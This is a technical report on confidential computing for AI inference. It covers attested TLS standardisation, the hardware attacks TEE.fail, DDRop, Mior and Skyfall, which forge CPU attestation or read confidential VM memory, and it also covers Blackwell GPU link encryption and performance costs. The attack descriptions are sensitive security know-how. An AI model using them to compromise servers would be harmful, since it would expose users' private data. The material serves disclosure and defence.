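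None of this identifies the machine's owner. In a diversion, the phone and the wrong server share the same secret, so evidence tied to that secret passes verification. *TEE Anchor* (2026) addresses this by having an organisation endorse its own machines, so a client can reject genuine evidence from anyone else's. It argues that extracting the TLS key would require physical access, which the organisation can prevent on machines it guards. That reasoning works for a customer who trusts the operator's building and staff. But WhatsApp's design also treats insiders at Meta as possible attackers, so an endorsement from Meta would provide little assurance without outside checks on the machines.

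### The IETF's unfinished standard

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has set up a working group, SEAT, to standardise attested TLS. Under its charter, the protocol must support fresh evidence for each connection, and the group is to work with researchers on formal analysis alongside the specification. Sardar (2026) describes SEAT as the first IETF working group with formal analysis in its charter. According to the IETF announcement, the group may add extensions to TLS but may not modify existing messages, which could rule out the proposed change to the server's signature message.

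The main disagreement is about when attestation should happen. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, want to keep it inside the handshake, so that applications don't need to change and both sides know the result as soon as the connection opens. Their August draft derives a value from the first message in each direction and the server's public key:

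$$v = F(H(M_1 \,\|\, M_2), H(K))$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the two messages, $K$ is the public key, and $F$ stands for the draft's derivation steps. The messages contain both halves of the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Sheffer and colleagues say this prevents replays and relays, and they recommend also using ordinary certificates to confirm the server's identity.

Sardar and colleagues object that the value contains no shared secret and so can't stop a relay, but this exact method isn't among the seven they tested. If the VM calculates the value itself, the draft's argument seems plausible, because an attacker who changes either half of the key exchange also changes $v$. But the draft also allows the TLS software to run outside the protected VM and pass the value in. A hostile host could then request evidence for its own connection. Sheffer and colleagues acknowledge that their design still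 needs formal validation.

The rival proposal sends the evidence after the handshake, using an existing standard for proving identity over an open TLS connection. When its proposers asked the group to adopt it in November 2025, 10 participants in a poll had read the draft and 16 had not, according to minutes in the IETF's *SEAT* records. The group had not yet agreed on the uses the standard should serve. Sardar's team had found a vulnerability in an older proposal for attestation during the handshake, and its proposers withdrew it on 23 July 2026. Sheffer and colleagues' draft was still an individual proposal in August, so companies that deploy attested TLS have to choose a method before the IETF has settled on one.

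## Forged CPU evidence: attacks on the processor beneath the GPU

Every method of tying evidence to a connection assumes that the CPU signs only accurate evidence. An attacker who can get false evidence signed can answer the phone's nonce with a new report that has the right launch digest and a valid signature, while a different program receives the prompt. This attack doesn't require replaying or relaying anything.

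Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 forged evidence in this way on the kinds of processor that confidential GPUs depend on. TEE.fail and DDRop use a small circuit board fitted between the processor and its memory, while Mior needs no physical access to the server. All three endanger prompts without breaking the GPU's encryption, firewalls or signing key, because the confidential VM handles each prompt before the GPU does and holds the keys for all traffic between the two.

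### Reading a VM and impersonating one

An attacker who can read the VM's memory gets both the warfarin question and the keys for the GPU. One who can also write to that memory can change the VM's programs, for instance to make them skip the GPU check.

An attacker who forges attestation runs a different VM, or an ordinary program with no protection, and gives it evidence that matches the trusted service. Users whose connections the attacker redirects then send their prompts to this substitute. The forgery can expose every later prompt from those users, but it reveals nothing the genuine VM has already received, because the attack does not touch that VM.

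A team at ETH Zurich and Google developed Skyfall, an attack on AMD processors that reads data but does not forge evidence. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that a hypervisor can make a VM fail to start after the processor has cached part of the VM's saved state. The processor then skips its usual clean-up, so the hypervisor can recover the leftover data through a known timing flaw. The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM, though they had changed its kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. They say a real attacker could instead advance the VM in small steps until the key appeared. On an AI server, such a key might protect the model's weights.

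### TEE.fail: recognising secrets by their ciphertext

On 28 October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack that requires control of the server's operating system and physical access to its memory modules. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of the work, describes an interposer that records traffic between an Intel or AMD processor and DDR5 memory, the type in current servers. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

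The interposer records only ciphertext, but the encryption is deterministic. If the processor stores content $P$ at address $a$ under the key $k$, the memory receives

$$C = E_k(a, P)$$

and nothing in this formula changes from one write to the next. The same content at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what a program was writing when a certain ciphertext appeared can recognise that content whenever the ciphertext appears again.

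This works best when the content can have only a few possible values, as when a program signs something. ECDSA, a common signature scheme, uses a new secret number for each signature. To save time, software splits this number into small groups of bits and looks up each group in a table. If each group has four bits, the table has 16 entries. By matching ciphertexts to entries, the attacker learns four bits from each lookup, so 64 lookups reveal a 256-bit number.

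That number gives away the permanent signing key. In the textbook version of ECDSA, a signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$. If $z$ is the hash of the message, $t$ the secret number and $n$ a public constant, the private key $d$ is

$$d = r^{-1}(s t - z) \bmod n$$

Anyone with the message and its signature knows every value on the right-hand side except $t$. Chuang and colleagues needed to watch only one signing operation to extract an Intel attestation key.

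The method is less suited to reading prompts, because even a sentence about warfarin has far too many possible wordings for a table of known ciphertexts. The interposer also covered only one memory channel, while Intel requires at least 16 for TDX, so the team had to change the operating system kernel to put the data they wanted on that channel.

But an attacker with the right key doesn't need to read the prompt from memory. The team extracted the key that certifies a processor's attestation keys. CENSUS had warned that Intel could also derive this key. With it, the team could certify their own attestation key and sign any TDX quote on any computer. The processor they took the key from had the status "UpToDate", Intel's highest level of trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, notes that one forged quote with nonsensical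 measurements still passed at that level.

The team then tested how this affected NVIDIA's attestation. They used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX VMs, to host a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model. Both ran without hardware protection but passed NVIDIA's attestation because the team had taken genuine evidence from a confidential GPU in another computer and presented it as their own.

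The GPU evidence was accurate, but it described a GPU that wasn't doing the work. Chuang and colleagues don't report extracting an NVIDIA key or forging a GPU report. The user has to rely on the VM to attest the right GPU, and here the evidence about the VM was false. Both checks would have succeeded for someone who typed a question into that chat interface, but they wouldn't have protected that person from the operator.

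On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted ECDSA signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential VM. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop an interposer on the memory bus. The summary doesn't mention extracting AMD's own attestation keys, so this result is a case of reading secrets, though it could still help an impostor. Many servers use ECDSA keys for TLS, and an attacker needs a server's TLS key to relay evidence that covers the matching public key.

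Neither Intel nor AMD offered a fix. Intel (2025) listed the fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and said it still considers such attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, can't change how current chips encrypt memory.

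### Why old data still decrypts

Another weakness of the same encryption is that server processors don't guarantee freshness, the property that a memory read returns the latest value written. This lets an attacker change what a program reads without knowing any key.

Suppose a block of memory contains the setting "access allowed", stored as the ciphertext $C_1$. The processor later changes the setting to "access denied" and sends the new ciphertext $C_2$ to the same address. If an attacker discards that write, the memory still contains $C_1$. The next read gives

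$$D_k(a, C_1) = \text{"access allowed"}$$

where $D_k$ is decryption with the same key. The key and the address are both correct, so the old setting decrypts without an error. An authentication tag stored beside the data wouldn't necessarily help, because discarding the write would leave the old tag in place too, and the old tag matches the old data.

On the PCIe link, the driver and the GPU prevent this by keeping a running count of messages. To do the same for memory, the processor would need a count for every block. A server with one tebibyte of memory, divided into blocks of 64 bytes, has

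$$\frac{2^{40}}{2^6} = 2^{34} \approx 17 \text{ billion}$$

blocks. That many counts would not fit on the chip. The processor could store them in memory and protect them with a tree of hashes whose root stays on the chip, but each read would then require extra lookups and checks.

SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting individual programs, defended against replay on personal computers, where it protected up to 512 megabytes of memory. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped those defences from the server version as part of the change that raised the limit to a terabyte.

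Stale data can also arise without a device on the memory bus. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes a report that a malicious hypervisor could change a setting to make AMD's Secure Processor ignore the CPU's caches. When the Secure Processor then copied a page, it might read an old version from memory and lose changes the VM had made in the cache. This threatens the integrity of the VM's data.

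### DDRop: writes that never arrive

DDRop is a circuit board that blocks chosen writes to memory. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues from KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham University and Google described it in *DDRop* (September 2026). The board corrupts a write command on its way to the memory module, so the module ignores it. The board also suppresses the module's error report, so the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

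The parts cost $159 per system when the team ordered enough for ten, not counting assembly or research. An attacker needs one visit of a few minutes to install the board, and must also control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that earlier DDR5 interposers such as TEE.fail's had to slow down the memory. DDRop runs at full speed, so the operator's customers and colleagues are less likely to notice it.

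On Intel processors, the attack targets page tables, which translate the addresses a VM uses into physical locations in memory. The TDX module keeps a confidential VM's tables encrypted so that the hypervisor can't edit them. When the module adds a page to these tables, it first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier, which decrypts into entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address on the server.

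What the attacker can do with this access depends on how TDX protects memory integrity. In the default mode, called logical integrity, the attacker's VM can corrupt another customer's encrypted data. It can't write meaningful values there, because that data uses a different key, and anything it writes decrypts as random noise. But one of the settings it can corrupt is the bit that allows debugging, and random noise has an even chance of switching that bit on. If the attempts are independent, five of them succeed with a probability of

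$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

With debugging on, the hypervisor can ask for the VM's memory in plain text. The team then restored the original ciphertext, so the victim VM kept running and its attestation status didn't change. This attack would expose a prompt in that VM and the keys for its GPU.

TDX also has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that detects when one VM tampers with data under another VM's key. This mode prevents the debugging attack, so DDRop can't read a customer's VM. It doesn't prevent the forgery, because the attacker changes data that belongs to their own VM. They start a VM with a back door and overwrite its recorded launch measurement with the measurement of a trusted one. The TDX module then produces a valid report with the false measurement, so the attacker can still impersonate the customer's VM.

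DDRop can also interfere with VMs on AMD's SEV-SNP, but De Meulemeester and colleagues demonstrated the forgery on TDX. They told Intel and AMD before publishing the attack.

### Mior: a table that was never filled in

A hostile host can get similar results on an AMD processor without touching the memory modules. A team at ETH Zurich demonstrated this with Mior, which the project's page describes as a "software-only attack" (*Mior*, 2026).

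AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips. A network called Infinity Fabric connects them and routes each read or write to main memory or to a device, as *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains. When SEV-SNP's protections start up, the Secure Processor fills in the Reverse Map Table, which records the owner and access permissions of each memory page. This table prevents the hypervisor from altering a confidential VM's pages.

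The team rerouted the Secure Processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card they controlled. They chose a card because they believe the Secure Processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return what it had received. The start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table in main memory was uninitialised, including the entry that should have protected the table itself. As with DDRop, trusted firmware had written safe starting values that never reached their destination.

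The hypervisor could now change the table. The team turned on debugging for a confidential VM that did not allow it, then used the Secure Processor's debugging commands to read and write the VM's memory. The Hacker News reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied the measurement of a harmless VM into a malicious one, so the malicious VM's attestation reports described the harmless software. Ciphertext hiding did not prevent either attack.

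WhatsApp's VMs run on SEV-SNP, and their launch rules forbid debugging. A Meta insider who could run Mior on one of these servers might override that rule. They could also start a VM that copied messages and give it a launch digest from the public log, even though the log would never include the malicious image.

The attack is software-only, but it requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The team modified the BIOS to leave the routing settings unlocked, then tested the attack on a single EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 processor. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be vulnerable, but they didn't have the equipment to change the BIOS on those machines.

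AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats both the hypervisor and the BIOS as hostile, so Mior is within its scope. AMD lists a firmware fix for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to deliver platform firmware to server makers in December. For Skyfall, it lists microcode with the same date and planned to deliver the platform firmware in November.

### What a visit to the server adds

The table compares the attacks by the access they need. "Not shown" means the published accounts don't demonstrate the result, though it may still be possible.

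| Attack | Software the attacker controls | Physical access | Reading a VM | Forging attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyfall | Hypervisor | None | Registers and some memory, on AMD | Not shown |
| Mior | Hypervisor and BIOS | None, if the server has a suitable device | Full read and write, on AMD | On AMD |
| DDRop | Hypervisor and BIOS | One short visit | On Intel, in the default mode | On Intel, in both modes |
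| TEE.fail | Operating system | Interposer on the memory bus | Certain secrets, on Intel and AMD | On Intel |

An intruder who takes over a hypervisor remotely, like the one at NHN Cloud, could try Skyfall immediately. Mior would be harder because it interferes with start-up, so the intruder would have to alter the BIOS and get the server to restart, giving the operator's staff more chances to notice. The operator already controls the BIOS and can restart a server at any time. AI servers also usually contain several GPUs, so a suitable device would probably not be hard to find.

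Both interposer attacks require physical access as well as control of the software. Physical access lets attackers break into systems even after the manufacturers have patched known flaws. The TEE.fail team broke a fully updated Intel machine, and The Hacker News reports that the DDRop team was the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

Software attacks are easier to repeat on many servers than DDRop attacks, which each need an interposer board in the machine. This difference matters less for forgery, because an attacker needs to break only one machine, which can be in their own home. A key extracted with TEE.fail then works on any computer. A guarded data centre protects the VMs inside it from interposers, but it doesn't stop an outsider from impersonating those VMs with a machine somewhere else. To prevent that, the client has to check whose processor signed the evidence.

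### Whose promise excludes the operator

Manufacturers and cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, writes that it "can keep the cloud provider from seeing what is being computed". But the provider owns the building and employs the people who replace failed memory modules, so if physical attacks are out of scope, the customer still has to trust the provider not to use them.

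The manufacturers' position has some merit. No chip can resist an attacker with unlimited time and equipment, so a threat model has to exclude some attacks. Server processors were designed for data centres with locked doors, cameras and staff records, and many attackers will never get inside one. Remote administrator access with a stolen password is a more common danger than physical tampering, and protecting against it is useful.

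Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is harder to defend now that they cost so little. A dishonest technician can easily afford a $159 board and install it in minutes, though some services had argued that physical attacks required expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory. De Meulemeester and colleagues also point to tampering during delivery and to governments that compel an operator to grant access, in which case the customer's data may be exposed even if the operator is honest.

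NVIDIA's threat model includes interposers on the server's main memory but leaves that defence to the CPU, while AMD and Intel exclude the attack from their threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's description could reasonably conclude that the CPU defends against it.

AMD also applies its scope inconsistently. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD refuses to fix an earlier attack on the memory modules because it lies outside the threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and lies outside the threat model, yet AMD released fixes for it as an additional layer of defence. The reason may be cost, since firmware can sometimes repair the second kind of flaw, whereas restoring freshness to memory would probably take new hardware.

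How much this matters depends on who the operator is. A hospital that rents a confidential GPU from a large cloud company may trust the company's physical security but not its software or remote staff. The promise of confidential computing fails almost completely on networks that let strangers rent out their own machines. These operators have the server at home, have time to attach an interposer, and have a financial motive. Chuang and colleagues found that many such networks accept any machine with valid attestation, wherever it is. They showed that a dishonest operator on BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without detection.

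WhatsApp falls between these cases. Meta's servers are in guarded buildings, but some of the people allowed inside are insiders the design is meant to keep out of users' messages. Meta's physical security can make an attack by one employee harder, but it can't protect users if the company itself decides to carry one out.

### What a verifier can and cannot detect

Firmware can fix Mior, and a verifier could confirm the fix by checking the firmware version, as with an earlier attack. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) also misdirected traffic on Infinity Fabric so that the Secure Processor would set up its protections incorrectly, and they too read VM memory and forged attestation. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, which appears to concern that attack, lists the minimum firmware version a verifier should accept for each processor series.

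| Processor series | Lowest SEV-SNP version | Fix released |
|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | 29, with mitigation bit 4 set | 2 December 2025 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 | 15 December 2025 |
| EPYC 9005 | 5 | 26 November 2025 |

The version numbers are not comparable between series. A verifier that required version 5 everywhere would accept an EPYC 9004 processor that was 23 versions too old, so a verifier has to identify the processor before applying a minimum.

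Passing this check doesn't show that a server is protected against later flaws. Mior exploits a different weakness and worked despite the fix for the earlier attack. The EPYC 9135 belongs to the 9005 series, so a server could have met the minimum of 5 and still been vulnerable to Mior. Customers have to raise the minimum again for Mior, but many can't do so until their server's maker has supplied the BIOS update, because their own VMs would fail attestation.

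A minimum version also works only while the signing keys are safe. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the attestation keys from AMD's Milan (7003 series) EPYC processors. Outdated firmware can't derive the keys for newer patch levels, but someone who has the root seed should be able to sign as if the chip had the latest patches. Comparing the reported patch level with AMD's certificate would not reveal the deception, because both would show the same false level.

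Nobody can confirm from a version number that a server is free of interposers. TEE.fail used a machine with Intel's best status, and DDRop leaves the victim's attestation unchanged. Intel's optional integrity mode is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Intel recommends it against attacks that make two addresses point to the same memory, but it stops only the DDRop attacks that target other customers' VMs.

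The remaining defence is to check where the processor is. Intel advises customers to find out how the machines they trust are physically protected, and notes that owners can identify their machines by the certificates used in attestation. Chuang and colleagues describe two similar approaches that some networks have begun to adopt. One is to verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre. The stricter one is to release secrets only to listed processors.

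A list of the processors in the operator's data centers stops an attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home, as long as that machine's processor isn't on the list. It doesn't help if an insider fits an interposer to a listed server. Usually only the operator knows enough to compile the list, so the customer has to trust the operator about where a processor is, which the hardware can't prove.

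## Blackwell and encrypted device links: which gaps newer hardware closes

A newer GPU can reduce what an attacker learns from the links between the CPU, the GPU and neighbouring GPUs, but it can't fix a CPU that signs false evidence. NVIDIA followed Hopper, the H100's generation, with Blackwell. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300 for large AI servers and the RTX PRO 6000 for smaller ones. Rubin is NVIDIA's third generation with confidential computing.

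| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | Encrypted by software, through staging buffers | The same in released software; the hardware is designed for direct encrypted access | Described as encrypted |
| Links between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted on the B200 and B300 | Described as encrypted |
| GPU memory | Behind firewalls, not encrypted | Apparently the same on the B200 and B300; encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000 | Described as protected, with no method given |
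| Attestation of several GPUs | Covers GPUs and switches | Covers GPUs, but not the software that sets up the links | Not described in detail |

### PCIe traffic still passes through the host's memory

According to NVIDIA's release notes for driver 580 (2025), the supported single-GPU modes for the B200 and RTX PRO 6000 both use a staging buffer, as on Hopper. Blackwell therefore keeps the arrangement that left message headers and "finished" signals readable on the H100. Gu and colleagues scanned only an H100, so their count of readable registers may not apply to Blackwell.

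The staging path has hardly become faster either. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports measurements made for Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit. In confidential mode, a single program context could send 11.3 gigabytes per second to a B300 and 10.0 to an H200, a Hopper GPU. With the mode off, both reached about 55. These measurements contradict Red Hat's description of the encryption as running at the full speed of the PCIe link.

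According to the release notes, Blackwell also did not yet support automatic replacement of encryption keys. Nertney and Mandakolathur, in their white paper updated the same month, write that NVIDIA's software does this on both generations. In the release notes, NVIDIA warns of the same limit in Hopper's multi-GPU mode, where an attacker could collect a large amount of ciphertext under one key and try to break it. Its workaround there is to shut down the VM and start it again, which creates new keys.

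### Encrypting the link in hardware

Two standards from PCI-SIG, the industry group that develops PCIe, could replace the staging buffer. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) moves the encryption from the driver into the hardware at each end of the link. The CPU's PCIe port encrypts a packet as it leaves, and the GPU decrypts it on arrival. IDE uses AES-GCM and counts the packets, so the receiver detects when an interposer changes, drops, repeats or reorders them.

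IDE authenticates packet headers but encrypts only the packet contents, unless an optional extension is used. Someone tapping the link could still see when packets travel, how large they are and which addresses they use.

IDE also doesn't determine which devices may read a VM's private memory. A hypervisor could connect a malicious card over an encrypted link. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets the VM examine the card and lock its settings before giving it access.

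### How a VM accepts a device

TDISP works on a device interface, which can be a whole GPU or a part of a device that the host assigns separately. The interface is always in one of four states. A trusted manager on the CPU moves it between them on the VM's behalf:

1. While the interface is **unlocked**, the host assigns its addresses and other settings.
2. The manager asks the device to lock the interface. In the **locked** state the settings are fixed, but the device still can't access private memory. The VM checks the device's certificates, its measurements and a report on the interface's settings.
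3. If the VM accepts the device, the manager sends a start request containing a random number that the device issued when it locked. The interface is now **running**, and the device can read and write the private memory that the VM has opened to it.
4. If something breaks the rules, the interface enters the **error** state. It stops trusted work and must keep the VM's data from leaking.

The TDX module acts as the manager in Intel's version, TDX Connect, and firmware on the Secure Processor does so in AMD's version, SEV-TIO. DDRop made the TDX module report a false measurement, and Mior misdirected the Secure Processor's writes, so TDISP would depend on components that attackers have already manipulated.

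Direct access should close several of the H100's gaps. The driver could keep its queues, pointers and signals in private memory, where the hypervisor can't read or change them. NVIDIA would have to rewrite the driver to do this, and the host would probably keep access to some control registers for managing the card.

TDISP also makes accepting a bad device more dangerous. With a staging buffer, an impostor GPU receives only what the VM sends it, whereas a running TDISP device can fetch data from private memory by itself. WhatsApp's original failure to check its GPUs could therefore have exposed more data under TDISP, unless the VM limited which pages the device could reach.

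### When the host resets a locked or running device

TDISP does not prevent a reset, which the host can still request at any time. The protocol controls what the device may do afterwards.

| State when the host acts | Forbidden change to a setting | Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | None is forbidden yet | The host sets up the device again |
| Locked | Error; the VM can't start the device | The lock is lost, and the VM has to begin again |
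| Running | Error; trusted access stops | Trusted access stops, and the VM has to lock, check and start the device again |

Forbidden changes include moving the device's addresses or switching off its memory access. The host can still change settings that don't affect security.

If the host reset the GPU halfway through the answer about warfarin, the phone would still receive only part of the answer. With the newer hardware, however, the GPU would lose access to the VM's private memory until the VM accepted it again, so the reset would be detectable.

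The protocol sets a definite point for repeating attestation, but a badly written recovery script could still start the interface without checking the measurements.

### Hardware support without released software

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TDISP as an alternative for Blackwell GPUs, given a compatible CPU and supported firmware and drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must also let IDE traffic through. Later in the same white paper, however, they say the feature is "in the future". The August 2025 release notes list no TDISP mode for any GPU.

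Tests from 2026 are consistent with this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes support for direct encrypted access as not yet shipping on its B200 system. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) also found staging buffers in use on their B300 machines. They work at Tinfoil, which sells private AI inference, and expect the problem to go away once software such as the Linux kernel supports direct encrypted access.

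A customer who rents a Blackwell GPU because its hardware supports TDISP may therefore get the older arrangement. The customer can't tell from the model number whether the VM accepts the GPU through TDISP, so it is useful to ask the cloud company.

### Encrypted links between GPUs

Blackwell's clearest improvement is that the B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, whereas Hopper leaves it unencrypted. An attacker who tapped the cables or took over a switch should therefore get only ciphertext of the intermediate results computed from a prompt.

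Software support came later than the hardware. According to the August 2025 release notes, a confidential VM could use only one Blackwell GPU. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a user found that NVLink did not appear in a VM with eight GPUs. The user was told that a later release would support it, and then reported that eight B200s worked with driver 590. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed encrypted links for up to eight B200s or B300s.

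Other software can still allow fewer GPUs. In May 2026, Red Hat's system for confidential containers accepted only one confidential GPU per group of containers, and Red Hat had tested it with only the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000. On that system, a model too large for one GPU could not use Blackwell's encrypted links to run across several.

Encryption also prevents the switches from adding up partial results from several GPUs, which they can do on Hopper to reduce traffic. Verma and Drean explain that Blackwell's design places the switches outside the trust boundary, so they no longer receive unencrypted numbers to add. The GPUs have to exchange the partial results and add them up themselves. This slows some programs, but the customer no longer has to trust the switches with the data.

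### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

The sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts data in GPU memory. The B200 benchmark describes prompts and weights as encrypted even there. Verma and Drean say the memory holds them unencrypted. Yin and Wang agree, citing Gu and colleagues' account of firewall-protected memory.

NVIDIA's documents explain part of the disagreement. The release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000 encrypts traffic to its "external video memory DRAM", but do not say this about the B200 or any Hopper GPU. Memory placement is a plausible reason for the difference. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory in separate chips on the card, and an attacker could try to tap the connections to them. The B200 and B300 use HBM, which sits in the same package as the processor. NVIDIA gave that placement as its reason for leaving the H100's memory unencrypted.

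However, one sentence in the white paper mentions keys used to "encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", without naming a GPU model. The phrase could refer to the RTX PRO 6000, or loosely to the data that passes between the two memories.

Speed tests can't establish whether a GPU encrypts its memory. Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode, a B300 did matrix arithmetic at 99.8% of its normal speed and ran a memory test at 91%. They consider this consistent with unencrypted memory. But hardware encryption can also be fast, since encrypted NVLink on the B200 keeps about 89% of its bandwidth in large copies.

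The B200 and B300 probably rely on firewalls, as Hopper does, while the RTX PRO 6000 also encrypts its memory. The benchmark is weak evidence against this, because it explicitly assumed the security guarantees and didn't test them. The wipe at a reset therefore matters as much on the B200 and B300 as it did on the H100, since anyone who got past the firewalls could read leftover prompts.

### Attesting a group of GPUs

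According to NVIDIA, attestation in Hopper's Protected PCIe mode measures the switches as well as the GPUs. The switches must be measured because they carry unencrypted data. The VM also receives all eight GPUs and all four switches in the server, so the host can't put another customer on the same links.

Blackwell lets several customers share the switches. According to Yin and Wang, a B300 server offers 15 GPU groups: one group of eight GPUs, two of four, four of two, and eight of one. Before the VM starts, a host program called Fabric Manager activates a group and sets up the routes between its GPUs. The team ran two confidential VMs side by side with two GPUs each, and each VM could see only its own pair. In one VM, the two GPUs exchanged 510 gigabytes per second, about 45 times what the VM could send to one GPU through staging buffers.

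The VM can check the CPU's evidence, each GPU's report and whether the links seem healthy. It can't check which version of Fabric Manager the host is running, how the host configured it, or the routing tables in the switches. Yin and Wang call this a trust gap and advise cloud companies to disclose it.

The severity of the gap depends on the encryption. A hostile host could presumably route traffic to the wrong GPU, but that GPU would receive ciphertext and should not have the key. The host could also break the links, but that would only stop the service. The bigger concern for a customer is whether each GPU agrees on link keys only with GPUs that the VM has attested. Yin and Wang don't describe this key exchange or demonstrate an attack on it. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into its own confidential VM and signing the routing tables.

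Tests of larger GPU groups are incomplete. Yin and Wang started two VMs with four GPUs each, and all the GPUs passed attestation, but the team ran no workloads in the VMs. A fault in the host's software stopped their test of all eight GPUs. Other teams have since measured the speed of eight-GPU systems, but not their security.

### Rubin's larger security domain

For Rubin, NVIDIA has extended the security domain from one server to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single domain of 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the links between them. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus and all NVLink traffic.

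If these descriptions are accurate, Rubin would close the PCIe gap that Blackwell's released software leaves open. But NVIDIA's product page doesn't explain how the encryption works, whether the memory inside each GPU is encrypted, or what a customer's evidence covers. In May 2026, Red Hat still described Rubin's protections as future features.

NVIDIA also makes the Vera CPUs, so an NVL72 customer would rely on one company for both the CPU's evidence and the GPU's. On a Hopper or Blackwell server with an Intel or AMD processor, the customer relies on a separate company for each.

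### What confidential mode costs on Blackwell

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the B200 benchmark on a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. In each comparison they ran the same model on the same GPUs and disks, once with TDX and the GPU's confidential mode and once with neither.

| Work | Throughput lost or time added |
|---|---|
| One GPU, standard SGLang software | 34 to 39% |
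| One GPU, with overlapping of steps switched off in both runs | About 2% |
| One GPU, with software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% at most settings |
| Four GPUs, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, adapted software | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs, at 16-bit precision | 10 to 13% |

The GPU's arithmetic is almost as fast as before. The delays come from communication, and especially from sending the GPU many small pieces of work. In confidential mode, one submission took 15.7 microseconds, up from 3.45. For a model with 9 billion weights, the serving program vLLM made about 185 submissions for each step of an answer. The expected delay per step is therefore

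$$185 \times (15.7 - 3.45) \approx 2{,}270 \text{ microseconds}$$

The measured delay was almost identical, at 2.28 milliseconds per eight-token step. The server handled eight requests at once and produced 1,772 tokens per second normally and 1,179 in confidential mode, so each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode.

The large loss in the table's first row instead comes from the GPU sitting idle. SGLang, a similar serving program, normally prepares the next step while the last token travels back to the CPU, but in confidential mode, copying that token makes the program wait. A patch that moves the waiting to a separate thread nearly eliminates the loss. Programs can also record a long series of GPU tasks and submit them all at once.

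The loss from confidential mode was larger for short answers. With eight GPUs and 1,024-token inputs, it was 14% for 256-token answers and about 1% for 2,048-token answers. Reading the input requires a burst of encrypted traffic between the GPUs, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more work.

Most of the delay that confidential mode adds to small messages between GPUs seems to come from setting up each exchange, not from encrypting NVLink. Verma and Drean measured an added delay of 9 to 13 microseconds for small exchanges on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt NVLink, and 10 to 15 on Blackwell, which does. Asad and Grunseid attribute the multi-GPU slowdown to NVLink encryption. In their tests, small writes between GPUs took 14.5 microseconds with confidential mode on and 3.7 with it off.

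Other measurements vary widely because the teams used different software and workloads. Yin and Wang found losses of 13 to 27% on a B300 with standard vLLM, though most of their figures came from single runs. Verma and Drean split a model across eight B300s and found that confidential mode more than doubled the time between tokens when the server handled only one request. NVIDIA measured throughput losses of 1 to 7.5% on B300s with adapted software. It advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its 14 throughput results reached that level. All four teams work for companies that sell confidential computing products or services, though three of them published results in which unmodified software performed poorly.

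These overheads also slow a service's recovery from a reset, because the VM has to send the model's weights through the staging buffer again. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gibibyte model onto a B300 with vLLM's standard loader. A loader that used several encrypted channels in parallel and prepared them in advance took 8.4 seconds.

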